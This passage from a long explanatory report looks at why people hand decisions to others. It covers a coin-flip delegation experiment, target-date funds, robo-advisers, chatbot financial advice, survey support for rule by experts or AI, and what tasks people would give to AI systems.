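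Depending on their group, participants saw two or all three of these facts about each potential delegate: how risky his choices were, whether his decisions were of high or low quality, and how much he had earned. High-quality decisions avoided bets that were worse than others available. Earnings were a very weak indicator of skill, since they depended on the coin and often came from a different set of choices. The instructions explained this. The researchers chose the five delegates so that the two with low quality ratings had the highest earnings.

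Half of the participants delegated the trivial choice, 51% the simple one and 62% the complex one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that complexity raised delegation by about 11 percentage points. This fits the idea that some people delegate to avoid a difficult decision, though oddly the simple task, which had six options instead of two, barely raised delegation.

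Few participants had a good financial reason to pay. The median participant lost between 14p and 25p by choosing badly in the simple task and about 7p or 8p in the complex one, so even a perfect delegate could have saved them only that much. At a price of £1, delegating the complex choice was a bad deal for everybody. In the trivial task, a delegate couldn't improve the odds.

Raising the fee from 10p to £1 reduced delegation by about 17 percentage points among people who couldn't see what the delegates had earned. When they could see earnings, which ranged from £2.50 to £8.50, the higher fee made no clear difference. Freer and colleagues think the large earnings made £1 look small.

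The earnings also affected whom people chose. When participants saw quality ratings but no earnings, over 90% of those who delegated picked a high-quality delegate. When they saw earnings but no quality ratings, over 90% picked one of the high earners, who were the low-quality delegates. When they saw both, about half still picked a low-quality delegate with a lucky record. These participants resembled the Canadian advisers and clients who chased past returns, although here the researchers had arranged for the low-quality delegates to have the lucky records.

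Some participants might have delegated just to finish sooner. In August 2025, the researchers therefore ran a follow-up in which 200 people had to complete the fifth choice before they could replace it with someone else's, so delegating took extra effort. People delegated about 7 percentage points less often than in the comparable groups of the main experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the most careful participants, who had answered every quiz question correctly at the first attempt, the rate barely dropped.

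### Whether this is blame shifting

Freer and colleagues conclude by elimination that people delegated to shift blame. In the trivial task, skill was useless and there was no risk to reduce. People still delegated when the delegates' earnings were hidden, which removed the temptation to follow a winner, and in the follow-up, where delegating saved no effort.

They use the term broadly, to cover avoiding a decision for any reason that isn't practical, and they suggest that future research should distinguish between the kinds of avoidance. Blame in the narrower sense is an unlikely motive here, because the participants were betting their own money in private, and no boss or victim would hear about it. Regret fits better, because at the end participants saw how the coin had landed and could work out whether the other side would have paid.

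Other motives could also explain why people delegated. After four nearly identical choices, a new screen offered a list of people to follow, and some participants may have chosen one out of curiosity, or because they assumed the researchers had included the option for a reason. The chance of losing 10p from a £1 allowance they had just received would hardly have deterred them. In the follow-up and the comparable groups, people delegated about 9 percentage points less often in the third set than in the first, which suggests that the novelty wore off. Some may also have thought that an investor with a "high" quality rating would be better at predicting coin tosses. The quiz doesn't rule this out, because it only tested whether they could calculate payoffs.

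The researchers' own figures also cast some doubt on the idea that some people have a settled wish to avoid deciding. If half of the participants had such a wish, we would expect the same people to delegate again and again. But 54% of those who delegated the trivial choice also delegated the simple one, compared with 49% of those who had made the trivial choice themselves. Eighteen percent delegated all three times, and about 16% would have done so if each decision to delegate had been independent of the others. The results look more like each person being nearly undecided every time than like two types of person.

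There is some evidence on the other side. People who agreed more with a statement that the researchers label "blameshifting" (apparently about tending to find fault with others) delegated slightly more often. But so did outgoing people and nervous people, and the researchers found no clear link overall between participants' characteristics and whether they delegated. A better test would offer some participants a button that costs 10p and does something useless, such as swapping the order of the two bets on the screen. If a third of them pressed it, we wouldn't need blame or regret to explain most of the delegation in the trivial task.

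### Why these people paid to delegate and others paid to keep control

Someone who knowingly pays to delegate a coin flip has a negative control premium, whereas most participants in the earlier laboratory games had a positive one. Freer and colleagues note the contrast with the results of Bartling and colleagues in Zurich and suggest that differences in incentives, timing, complexity and what people knew about the delegates could explain some of it.

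The Zurich agent wanted a different version of the project from the principal, while the delegates here had made choices for themselves and had no reason to harm anyone who later copied them. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because people in France and Japan paid to keep control even from a computer program with no interests of its own.

The trivial task also gave people almost nothing to control. Most of the principals in Zurich refused to pay to roll the dice themselves, so perhaps people value control only over decisions that seem to matter. Participants in the experiment with coloured shapes kept control over random guesses, but on average they believed they were right more than half the time. This explanation fits the simple task less well, because choosing carefully did matter there and 51% delegated anyway.

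Participants here also got to choose whom to copy, and comparing five investors may be more interesting than choosing between two identical bets. In Holzmeister and colleagues' experiment, people could not choose their delegate, and only 17 to 38% delegated. In an earlier experiment on copying other traders, participants had 80 to choose from, and 35% delegated. Freer and colleagues speculate that five is an attractive number to choose from. The experiments differ in many other ways, but if the choice of investor did attract participants, delegation rates partly measure how much people enjoy picking a delegate.

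The most important difference may be in what the experiments could detect. The Zurich method measured, in money, how much each person wanted to keep or give up control. Freer and colleagues let people pay to delegate but not to avoid delegating. A participant who would have paid 50p to make her own choice therefore looked the same as one who didn't care but saw no reason to spend 10p. The half who kept the decision could include many people with a positive premium, and the group's average premium could be positive too. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone values control for its own sake, unless curiosity or confusion explains most of the delegation.

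### Selling the fund, keeping the shares

Real investors may also use fund managers as someone to blame. They tend to hold on to shares that have lost money but to sell funds that have, and Chang, Solomon and Westerfield (2016) attribute the difference to who made the mistake. As Freer and colleagues summarise the argument, selling shares she picked herself at a loss forces an investor to admit that her own choice was wrong, which she can put off by keeping them. When a fund loses money, she can blame the manager instead and get rid of him by selling.

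This evidence has an advantage over the coin-flip experiment because it comes from decisions people made about their own savings, outside an experiment. But blame isn't the only possible explanation. Investors who believe that a fund's recent returns reveal its manager's skill, as many of Freer and colleagues' participants seemed to, would sell a losing fund because they expect it to keep losing. The same people might keep a losing share because they expect it to recover. And an investor who sells a fund still has to admit that she picked the wrong manager, unless an adviser made the choice for her.

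Even if the blame explanation is right, it accounts better for how investors treat a delegate than for why they hired one. An investor may buy a fund because it is an easy way to own shares in hundreds of companies, and realize only when it falls that she can blame someone else. She can also sell whenever she likes, so she gives up far less control than someone who hands over a decision permanently.

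## Target-date funds and robo-advisers

Investors who don't want to manage their own money can use a target-date fund or a robo-adviser instead of hiring a person. A robo-adviser builds and rebalances a portfolio by algorithm, based on the client's answers to a questionnaire. Many of the millions of Americans who use one or the other never chose to, so the number of users is not strong evidence that people want to delegate.

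### Investing by retirement year

A saver picks a target-date fund by the year she expects to retire, such as 2060, and the fund's managers choose the investments and adjust the mix as she ages. Suppose a fund keeps 90% of its money in shares until she is 40 and then moves 1.6 percentage points a year into bonds. She will have 82% in shares at 45 and 50% at 65. The investment company Vanguard also starts its schedule at 90%. The usual reason for starting high is that a young worker who loses money in a crash has decades of pay ahead to make up for it. The schedule depends only on the retirement year, so a nurse with a secure job and a builder with an irregular income get the same portfolio if they expect to retire in the same year.

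Vanguard's annual report *How America Saves* (2026) covers 4.6 million accounts in workplace pensions whose records the company keeps. The table gives the average percentage that savers of different ages held in shares.

| Age | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 | 64% | 90% |
| 45–49 | 69% | 81% |
| 65–69 | 53% | 54% |

In 2005, savers in their late twenties held less in shares than people twenty years older, the reverse of the recommended schedules. That pattern has since changed, which Vanguard attributes largely to target-date funds and professional management. The funds also prevent extreme portfolios. Among savers who built their own, 24% held either no shares or only shares, while almost everyone with a single target-date fund had between 51% and 90% in shares. Many people probably end up with a better portfolio this way than they would have built themselves.

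### How many savers chose the fund

In 2025, 61% of savers in Vanguard's plans had their whole account in a single target-date fund, up from 42% in 2015 and 2% in 2005. Over nearly the same period, the share of plans with automatic enrolment rose from 10% to 61%. Among employers that designate an official default investment, 98% now use a target-date fund. In PLANADVISER's *Participants Want Simplified Investments in DC Lineups, per Vanguard*, Jeffrey Clark, who leads Vanguard's research on these pensions, called automatic enrolment revolutionary for the funds. People often stay with a default they never wanted, so the share of savers in a single fund doesn't by itself show how many wanted to delegate the choice.

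Vanguard divides everyone who holds a target-date fund by the type of plan they belong to.

| | Plan enrols staff automatically | Staff must sign up |
|---|---|---|
| One target-date fund and nothing else | 54% | 22% |
| Target-date fund mixed with other funds | 14% | 10% |

Vanguard concludes that about a third of these investors selected their funds voluntarily. Among those with everything in one fund, the figure is 22 out of 76, or 29%. If the same share applies to the 61%, about 18% of all savers chose to put everything in a target-date fund, and the other 43% were in plans that enrol people automatically.

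The table sorts people by their plan rather than by what they did. Since 89% of plans designate a default fund and only 61% enrol people automatically, at least 28% have a default but leave it to employees to join. An employee who joins one of these plans without naming a fund presumably gets the default, yet Vanguard's method would count her as having chosen it. Conversely, some people who were enrolled automatically would have picked the same fund anyway.

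Another way to estimate demand is to count all eligible employees, including those who don't save. Where enrolment is automatic, 94% take part and 65% of those hold a single target-date fund, or 61 of every 100 eligible employees. Where staff must sign up, 64% take part and 53% of those hold one, or 34 of every 100. If the two kinds of employer were otherwise alike, automatic enrolment would account for 27 of the 61. But large employers are more likely to enrol staff automatically, and some of the 34 will have been put in a default fund after signing up. Still, a substantial minority of American employees would probably put all their pension savings in a target-date fund without anyone placing them there.

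Managed accounts, in which a firm runs the portfolio for each saver, are a cleaner measure of the choice to delegate. The official defaults in Vanguard's plans are all target-date or balanced funds, so someone with a managed account has almost certainly asked for it. Where employers offer one, 9% of savers use it. Managed accounts are most common among people earning $100,000 to $150,000 (12%) and least common among those earning under $15,000 (2%). Use of a single target-date fund instead falls with pay, from 90% of the lowest-paid savers to 44% of those earning $150,000 or more. Pay is only part of the explanation, because better-paid staff have often been in their jobs longer and may have picked their funds before the default existed.

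In 2025, only 1% of investors with a single target-date fund moved money between funds, compared with 13% of other investors. Inertia could explain this difference as easily as a wish to delegate. Few people follow one fund's schedule all the way to retirement, since the typical worker holds a target-date fund for just four years, according to slides by Greig.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

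Nobody enrols people in a robo-adviser by default, so using one is better evidence that someone wants to delegate than holding a target-date fund is. At the American brokerage Schwab, a client fills in a short questionnaire about her goals, her risk tolerance and when she will need the money. The service then gives her one of more than 80 portfolios of funds, monitors it daily and rebalances it when necessary.

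Suppose a client's answers give her a risk score of 6 out of 10, which the service matches to 60% shares and 40% bonds. She invests $10,000, and then shares rise by 20% while bonds stay flat. She now has $7,200 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, so shares make up about 64% of her portfolio. To get back to 60%, the algorithm sells $480 of shares and buys bonds with the money. She doesn't have to notice that the balance has changed, or bring herself to sell investments that have just done well.

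Robo-advisers are also cheap. Two of the largest, Betterment and Wealthfront, charge 0.25% a year. The saver in the earlier example, who invested 100,000 at 5% for 30 years, would end up with about 402,000 after that fee, but 324,000 after a human adviser's 1%. Schwab charges no fee, but it keeps around 10% of the portfolio in cash and earns interest on that cash, according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Scraps its Premium Robo Advisor Platform*. If cash returns 3 percentage points a year less than the investments it replaces, this costs the client 0.3% of the portfolio a year, slightly more than Betterment's fee.

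### Who gains from automated advice

The benefits of robo-advice depend heavily on how diversified investors already were. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, working paper 2018, published 2019) studied a tool that calculated how much of each stock an Indian brokerage's clients should hold and let them make all the necessary trades with one click. Clients who had held fewer than ten stocks diversified, and their portfolios became much less volatile. Returns also improved for the less diversified investors. Those who were already well diversified traded more, and so paid more in fees, but their returns did not improve on average. Both groups still made common mistakes, such as selling winners too early and buying whatever had just gone up, but less often.

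People who adopt a tool may be about to change their habits anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore looked at days when the brokerage had its advisers phone clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. The results held. This is better than comparing users with everyone else, but clients who agreed to try the tool may still have been more ready to change than those who missed the call.

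No trade went through without the Indian clients' approval. D'Acunto and colleagues think this control may help overcome algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. Their view fits the earlier finding that people would accept a superior algorithm if they could influence its prediction slightly. But the control also left clients free to trade too much.

Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service, by contrast, trades for its clients automatically. Clients of this hybrid service also deal with a human adviser, who explains the plan and can adjust it within limits before they sign up. Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, followed more than 80,000 clients who had managed their own investments before joining. Utkus worked at Vanguard. The clients' median age was 65, and half had more than $282,000 invested.

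| Average portfolio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In index funds | 47% | 83% |
| In foreign funds | 10% | 32% |
| In cash | 22% | 1% |
| Annual cost of the funds | 0.19% | 0.09% |

Clients' returns improved relative to their risk, mainly because they took less risk. But the service charged most clients 0.30% a year on top of the funds' costs, so their total costs roughly doubled, from 0.19% to 0.39%. For someone who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio, the extra cost could easily outweigh the benefit.

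The investors with the most to gain, those with volatile portfolios, expensive funds and few foreign investments, were the most likely to sign up for the robo-adviser and the least likely to quit. We would expect this if they delegated to get a better result. After joining, they spent less time on investment decisions but logged in more often to check how much money they had. Like P10, the patient with Parkinson's disease, they seem to have wanted information while leaving the decisions to someone else.

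Carrying out financial advice seems to matter as much as giving it. Rossi and Utkus cite an experiment in which Bhattacharya and colleagues offered German households unbiased advice that would have helped them, but very few followed it. Most of those households would presumably have been better off with a service that made the trades for them, though their failure to act doesn't show that they would have wanted one.

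### A person beside the algorithm

Some investors seem to want contact with a person as well as a good portfolio at a low price. Rossi and Utkus found that people who had contact with human advisers were much more likely to join the Vanguard service and less likely to leave it, though this may be partly because keen clients arranged more calls. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Greig and colleagues showing that clients value human advisers' soft skills and emotional support, and suggests that robo-advisers may have spread slowly partly because they lack these. This is close to the idea that clients pay advisers for peace of mind.

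People can be willing to trust an algorithm with money. In the online experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues, investors delegated most often when the delegate was an algorithm. But investors may need little reassurance about a single investment in an experiment, while a retired couple living off their savings may want to phone somebody when the market falls.

Offering access to a human planner cheaply has proved difficult. Schwab decided to close its premium robo-adviser in early 2026. Clients had paid a $300 starting fee and $30 a month for access to qualified planners. David Goldstone, an analyst quoted by The Daily Upside, said that such services are hard to expand because every group of new clients needs more staff. Schwab's basic service, which has no planners, had attracted more than $80 billion and stayed open. UBS and US Bank also withdrew from the business. Betterment took over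 Wealthsimple's American accounts in 2021 and those of Goldman Sachs' Marcus Invest in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Ellevest exits robo-advice business, transfers assets to Betterment*. Ellevest's clients later moved to Betterment too.

InvestmentNews' *Schwab's decision to shut down Intelligent Portfolios Premium analyzed* (2026) argues instead that clients of human advisers pay for someone who knows them well, and that short calls with a rotating group of planners were no substitute. It adds that robo-advisers never took many clients from human advisers because they mostly served people who would otherwise have managed their own money. Its authors work in the advice industry and so have an interest in this conclusion, but if they are right, much of the demand for robo-advisers comes from people who want less work, while people who want someone else to take charge still hire a person.

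### Asking a chatbot

People can discuss their finances with chatbots such as ChatGPT for little or nothing, but estimates of how many Americans do so vary widely. Choukhmane and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that around half of American and British adults have done so. The Gallup poll in Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* gives a much lower figure, as do the surveys in El Issa and Renter's *Americans Are Using Chatbots for Financial Advice* and Walster and Waters's *The Early Adopters*.

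| Source | Group | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Online sample, past three months | 48% |
| El Issa and Renter | Americans, any question about personal finance | 26% |
| Kemp | Americans who sought financial guidance in the past year | 18% |
| Walster and Waters | People surveyed in 2025, for financial advice | 7% |

About three-quarters of Americans had sought guidance, so Gallup's figure works out to roughly one in seven of all adults. Gallup polled over 5,000 people in March and April 2026, drawn from a panel built to represent the population. Choukhmane and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys and whose members probably use AI more than most people. The wording of the questions matters too, because someone who asked a chatbot what an index fund is might not say she had sought advice.

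To judge the quality of the advice, Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write messages to a chatbot describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated people who asked for advice every year from age 22 to 89 and followed it exactly. At each age, they took a message from someone in a similar position, changed details such as income and savings to fit, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest.

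The advice was better than the researchers had feared. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. On average, they held about 65% of their money in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and the proportion fell after age 45, though less steeply than in a typical target-date fund. Two other models gave similar results. But the chatbot told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. It also let portfolios drift as markets moved, so the investor in the earlier example would have stayed at 64% in shares. When the researchers wrote the messages themselves and included full financial details, the advice on spending improved, but the chatbot still let portfolios drift.

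The results also depended on who was asking. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that simulated people who followed the advice given to users who had never asked AI about money had almost $100,000, or 6%, less at 60 than those who followed the advice given to experienced users. The AI also recommended smaller holdings of diversified share funds in response to women's messages than to men's. About two-thirds of this gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest remained when the researchers labelled the same message as coming from a man or a woman. A target-date fund needs only a retirement year, so it leaves much less room for such differences.

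The simulation probably overstates how much chatbots will change people's finances, since real users often won't follow the advice. Among the Americans in El Issa and Renter's survey who had acted on a chatbot's advice, 39% thought it had helped their finances and 29% thought it had hurt them. These are people's own impressions, and a fall in the market could make good advice look bad.

Few people seem ready to let AI take charge of their money. In the Gallup poll, 3% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, and 79% had at least some confidence in human advisers. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* describes a TD Bank survey in which 55% said they would rather wait longer for a recommendation than rely on one that came only from an AI agent, while 30% preferred a faster one even with less human involvement.

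Someone who gets investment advice from a chatbot usually still has to decide whether to follow it and place the trades herself, so she has delegated very little. The chatbot is like a doctor who recommends a treatment but leaves the decision to the patient. She also can't easily pass on the blame. Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner quoted in The Korea Times' *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (2026), points out that no AI is a fiduciary, an adviser legally required to act in the client's interest.

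## Citizens who would leave political decisions to others

Citizens of a democracy already delegate most political decisions, but unlike an investor with an adviser, they can replace their delegates only at elections. Someone who tells a pollster that experts should run the country is therefore mostly choosing between delegates. How much control she would give up depends on whether she could still remove the experts, which the best-known survey questions leave out.

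### Stealth democracy

The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse wrote in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that "the last thing people want is to be more involved in political decision making." They had run focus groups around the United States in 1997 and a survey in 1998. Nearly a third of the survey respondents agreed that government would run better if successful business people made the decisions. About as many agreed that it would run better if decisions were left to "non-elected, independent experts rather than politicians or the people". Nearly half agreed with at least one of these statements.

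Many people in the focus groups admitted they had better things to do than take part in politics. In *The Perils of Voice and the Desire for Stealth Democracy*, Theiss-Morse (2002) quotes a woman called Carol, who had gone to city council meetings only because a class required it and no longer went. She explained, "Wheel of Fortune is on. I'm comfortable. It's cold out."

Theiss-Morse thinks Americans also overestimate how much they agree with each other. In the 1998 survey, 80% believed there was wide agreement about the country's most important problem, but only 6.5% gave the most common answer, crime. Someone who thinks everybody wants the same things will see a debate in Congress as bickering and governing as a technical job that a good manager could do quietly. In a stealth democracy, people don't notice the government making decisions unless they look.

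Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that people still want to be sure officials would take them seriously if they ever asked for something, much as some Parkinson's patients wanted the final say without expecting to use it. They argue that people also want rulers who can't enrich themselves, and put up with getting involved in politics mainly to keep greedy politicians in check. In *Attitudes toward Specific Processes*, a chapter of the book, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse report that respondents wanted to move some power from elected officials to the people but keep the officials.

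They also ran an experiment in which some people could tell a self-interested decision maker what they wanted before she decided. These people were more upset with the outcome and the process than people who had no chance to speak. By contrast, in research by Tom Tyler and colleagues on an Illinois court that handled traffic offences and misdemeanours, people accepted rulings more readily if they felt they had been able to make their case. Theiss-Morse attributes the difference to the judge having no stake in the result. She takes the experiment as a warning against pushing people to participate, but it could equally show that people like having a say when they trust the person listening.

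### An invitation from a member of Congress

Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, tested whether people stay out of politics because they dislike it or because they think it is corrupt. If the reason is dislike, as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue, people should lose interest in politics as it gets cleaner, because they would no longer need to keep watch.

In 2008, the researchers asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved in politics if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if they had more. Of these, 62% said that less influence would make them more interested and more influence would make them less interested. Only 8% showed the opposite pattern, which the stealth theory predicts. The other 30% gave the same answer both times. The two questions appeared on one screen,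 always in the same order and without a "no difference" option, so some people may have just reversed their first answer for the second, but that is unlikely to account for a ratio of nearly eight to one.

People can say they would get involved without having to do so. In a 2006 survey, 83% of respondents were at least somewhat interested in a session where citizens discuss issues, but interest was about the same whether the session lasted an hour or a whole day. Many of them were probably not thinking about the time it would take.

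Neblo and colleagues therefore offered people the real thing.

1. In 2006, they asked random samples of people in 13 congressional districts whether they would join an online discussion of immigration policy with their own member of Congress.
2. Taking part meant answering four surveys, reading background material and being online for an hour at a fixed time. In principle, 65% agreed.
3. The researchers randomly assigned some of those who agreed to a session, and 34% of these people turned up.

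If the researchers had invited everyone who agreed, about 22% of the people they originally asked would have come. That is a lot for a discussion of immigration policy on a set evening, but nearly four in five would still have stayed away. The samples also came from a panel of people who regularly answer online surveys, and they may be more willing than most to take part in things.

People who agreed more with the stealth statements were more likely to accept the invitation, as were people with lower incomes. But among those who accepted, people with high stealth scores were not clearly more or less likely to turn up. People who trusted the government were also more likely to accept, though under the stealth theory they should have been content not to take part.

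The prospect of meeting a member of Congress had not made people with high stealth scores any keener when the session was only hypothetical. Neblo and colleagues think a real invitation changed their minds because it showed that this particular politician wanted to listen. They support this by noting that stealth scores made no difference to whether people accepted an invitation to talk to a policy expert instead. Some may also have welcomed a chance to tell off a politician they distrusted.

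Because the politicians kept their votes, the experiment shows that many people want to be heard, but not that they want to decide. Most patients want something similar from their doctors. People's reasons for not being interested in such sessions are also familiar from medicine. Of the 17% who were uninterested in the hypothetical session, 42% said they didn't know enough and 31% said they were too busy. Only 15% cited a lack of interest in politics, while 26% wanted more power than the session offered, objecting that it wouldn't lead to a binding decision.

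### Agreeing with both sides

Neblo and colleagues also repeated the original stealth statements, but let people answer "neither agree nor disagree" and added an opposing statement for each. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

| Stealth statement | 1998 survey | 2006 survey, with a neutral answer | Agreed with the contrasting statement, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials should stop talking and act | 86% | 66% | 92% |
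| Compromise is selling out one's principles | 60% | 43% | 83% |
| Government would run better if business people decided | 32% | 18% | 73% |
| Government would run better if independent experts decided | 31% | 13% | 80% |

The contrasting statement in the last row was that the people and their elected representatives, not unelected experts, should have the final say. In the top row, it was that officials should debate thoroughly before making major changes. At least 58% of people must have agreed both with that and with telling officials to stop talking. These views can be consistent, since someone can value debate and still think that most of the debate she sees on the news is a waste of time.

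Follow-up interviews suggest that people also interpreted the business statement in different ways. Many who agreed with it thought successful business people would make good candidates for office, but did not want oil executives to write energy policy.

A minority of the people who agree with the stealth statements may be antidemocratic rather than frustrated democrats. Neblo and colleagues cite Peter Muhlberger, who found that opposition to public debate tends to go with other antidemocratic attitudes, such as authoritarianism.

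### Support for rule by experts

Support for expert rule looks much higher in international surveys. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* covers a 2023 survey of 24 countries. In the median country, 58% said it would be a good way to govern if experts, not elected officials, made decisions according to what they thought best for the country. The figure was about 80% in Hungary and India and about 40% in Brazil, France and Israel. Support had risen in most countries since 2017.

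But Pew asked about each system separately, and median approval was 77% for representative democracy and 70% for direct votes by citizens on major issues. In a country with these shares, at least 35% of people would have to approve of rule by both elected representatives and experts. They may imagine the two working together, or they may just be saying that experts sound like a good idea. According to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2016), people may have different things in mind when a survey mentions unelected experts.

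Pew's question also had experts replacing only elected officials, while the American stealth statement had them replacing "politicians or the people". Mentioning the people probably makes expert rule less attractive. In a December 2025 poll by YouGov for *The Economist*, 61% of Americans agreed that the people, not experts or elites, should make most political decisions. But 56% agreed that ordinary people often lack the information to make good policy decisions, so at least 17% agreed with both statements.

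Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, looked for people who consistently preferred expert rule. In nine European countries, they measured whether people thought an elite should govern, valued expertise, and were hostile to ordinary politics, then grouped those with similar answers. About 12% fitted a technocratic profile, rising to between 13% and 20% in southern and eastern Europe. People with a populist profile also wanted more expertise in politics, but differed in their view of elites. Many more people therefore want politicians to listen to experts than want experts to rule.

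### How much of this is distrust?

One explanation for wanting others to make political decisions is distrust of politicians. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 47% of people across 25 countries thought few or none of their elected officials were honest. LSE's figures for Cyprus fit this explanation. Support for expert rule there rose from under 30% in 2008 to about 54% in 2015, a period that included the collapse of the country's banks.

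However, distrust explains little about who holds these views. In the 2006 survey by Neblo and colleagues, the correlation between stealth scores and trust in government was only −0.10, so trust accounted for about 1% of the variation in stealth scores. Bertsou and Caramani found that technocratic citizens were dissatisfied with the political system but trusted political institutions more than populists did. They were also better educated and more interested in politics, so they don't much resemble Carol.

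Trust in the experts may matter at least as much. In a Pew survey, 59% of Americans who thought public health officials had handled COVID-19 well said expert rule would be a good system, compared with 35% of those who thought the officials had done badly. Party loyalty probably explains some of this gap, but the gap still suggests that many people judge expert rule by whether they like the experts they have seen.

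### Letting AI decide

An AI system might seem to suit people who want rulers with nothing to gain, since it can't take bribes or run for re-election, though the company that built it may have its own interests. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a survey in which 25% of respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about the running of their country, and 70% thought digital transformation needed controlling to avoid harm to society. The question, as quoted, doesn't define "important decisions" or specify whether anyone could overrule the AI.

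People seem more comfortable when AI shares power with politicians. In a 2024 study described in the same paper, over 60% of participants would approve of a system that gave AI 25% of the decision-making weight and politicians 75%. Participants were more willing to give AI some weight on technical questions, but even there they preferred to defer to human experts.

A weight of 25% could give the AI a good deal of power, although it may sound like an advisory role. Suppose that each decision is a vote, with 60% of politicians in favour and 40% against. Those in favour have 45% of the total weight (60% of 75%) and those against have 30%. If the AI is against, its side wins by 55 to 45. The AI would decide any vote in which neither side had two-thirds of the politicians, including many votes along party lines. Some participants may have approved of the system without realising this. Others may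 have read "weight" as a promise to take the AI's view into account.

Experiments that distinguish advice from decisions are consistent with these surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich on decisions in public administration. Participants considered it more legitimate for AI to support human decision makers than to replace them, and consistently considered it illegitimate for AI to decide alone. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

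*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,198 people considered government decisions about tax, welfare and bail. Asked whether "this government" should use more or less AI, they answered "less" 49% of the time and "more" 19% of the time, and otherwise said the level was just right. They answered after reading scenarios that the researchers had varied, so the figures shouldn't be read as an ordinary opinion poll. Some scenarios involved only human officials, while others concerned dependence on AI, or whether people could assess its decisions and contest them. Reading about a decision they can't contest may make people more likely to want less AI.

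Participants also had little trust in their government, rating it 3.0 out of 7 on average. Even so, most did not want it to use more AI, perhaps because the government would be running the system. Citizens who prefer experts because they see politicians as self-serving may expect politicians to misuse AI.

Supporters of "augmented democracy" propose instead giving each citizen an AI agent that she could set up to reflect her preferences and that might vote on her behalf. A citizen who could check and override her agent would give up less control than she does by electing a politician for several years. The surveys described above asked about AI making decisions for a whole country, so they provide little evidence about whether people would want such an agent.

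### Less say, or someone better in charge

Some citizens do want less say, but probably far fewer than the nearly half of Americans who agreed with one of the two less democratic stealth statements. Around one in ten seems a more reasonable guess. In the later American surveys, 13% agreed outright with leaving decisions to experts, and 8% said they would become less interested in politics if it got cleaner. In Europe, 12% fitted the technocratic profile. These figures measure different things, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

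Most of the others seem to want more honest or more competent people in charge, to be heard when they ask, and to be able to remove whoever lets them down. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are probably right that they don't want to spend many evenings on politics, since most of the people Neblo and colleagues approached would not have come to a session. But people who skip meetings may still care a great deal about being able to vote out the people who hold them.

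A survey could test this by describing the same panel of experts to all respondents, then telling half that voters could dismiss the panel at the next election and the other half that nobody could. If support for the panel were much lower in the second group, that would be good evidence that people want a different delegate but want to keep the power to replace it. The same test would work for an AI system.

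## What people hand over to AI systems

A woman planning a holiday is taking advice if she asks a chatbot which Greek island to visit and then makes up her own mind. If she picks the island herself and has an AI agent book the flights, she is handing over a task. She hands over the decision only if she gives the agent a budget and a week in May and lets it choose where she goes. The boundaries aren't sharp, since an agent that books flights has to judge whether a cheaper fare is worth a stop in Frankfurt. Even so, we can't tell much about how many people want AI to decide for them from how many "use AI".

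### The tasks people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each respondent considered one imaginary task from each of nine areas of life, such as booking travel or finding out what might be causing a symptom. They said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole thing. Answers ran from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4). The table shows six of the nine areas.

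| Area of life | Average answer (0 to 4) | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | 10% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10% |

Even in mental health, where AI was least welcome, 68% of respondents wanted it to do at least a little. Views on personal finance were more divided than the average suggests, with 17% wanting the AI to do everything and 19% wanting it to do nothing. The respondents were probably friendlier to AI than most Americans. All had used it before, more than half used a chatbot every day, and 62% had a positive attitude to it.

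Trust was the best predictor of how much people would hand over. After adjusting for other differences, people who trusted the AI completely wanted it to do about 1.9 points more on the scale than people who didn't trust it at all. People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI did the activity wanted it to do less, but the gap between the most and least worried was only about 0.3 points. Trust affects V(delegate) in the earlier inequality, so people seem to care mostly about whether the AI will do the job well. But the question about fulfilment is a poor measure of i, the intrinsic value of control, because it is about the pleasure of doing something, and someone who loves cooking may still be happy to let an AI choose the recipe.

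Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for other factors, possibly because people with the strongest concerns weren't in the sample. National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* cites a Pew finding that 51% of Americans had avoided AI chatbots, with privacy a leading reason.

Respondents would pay for an automated version of 71% of the tasks, and the median price was $10 per use. They would be paying mainly to have the work done, so this isn't a negative control premium.

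### Whether people ask for the last word

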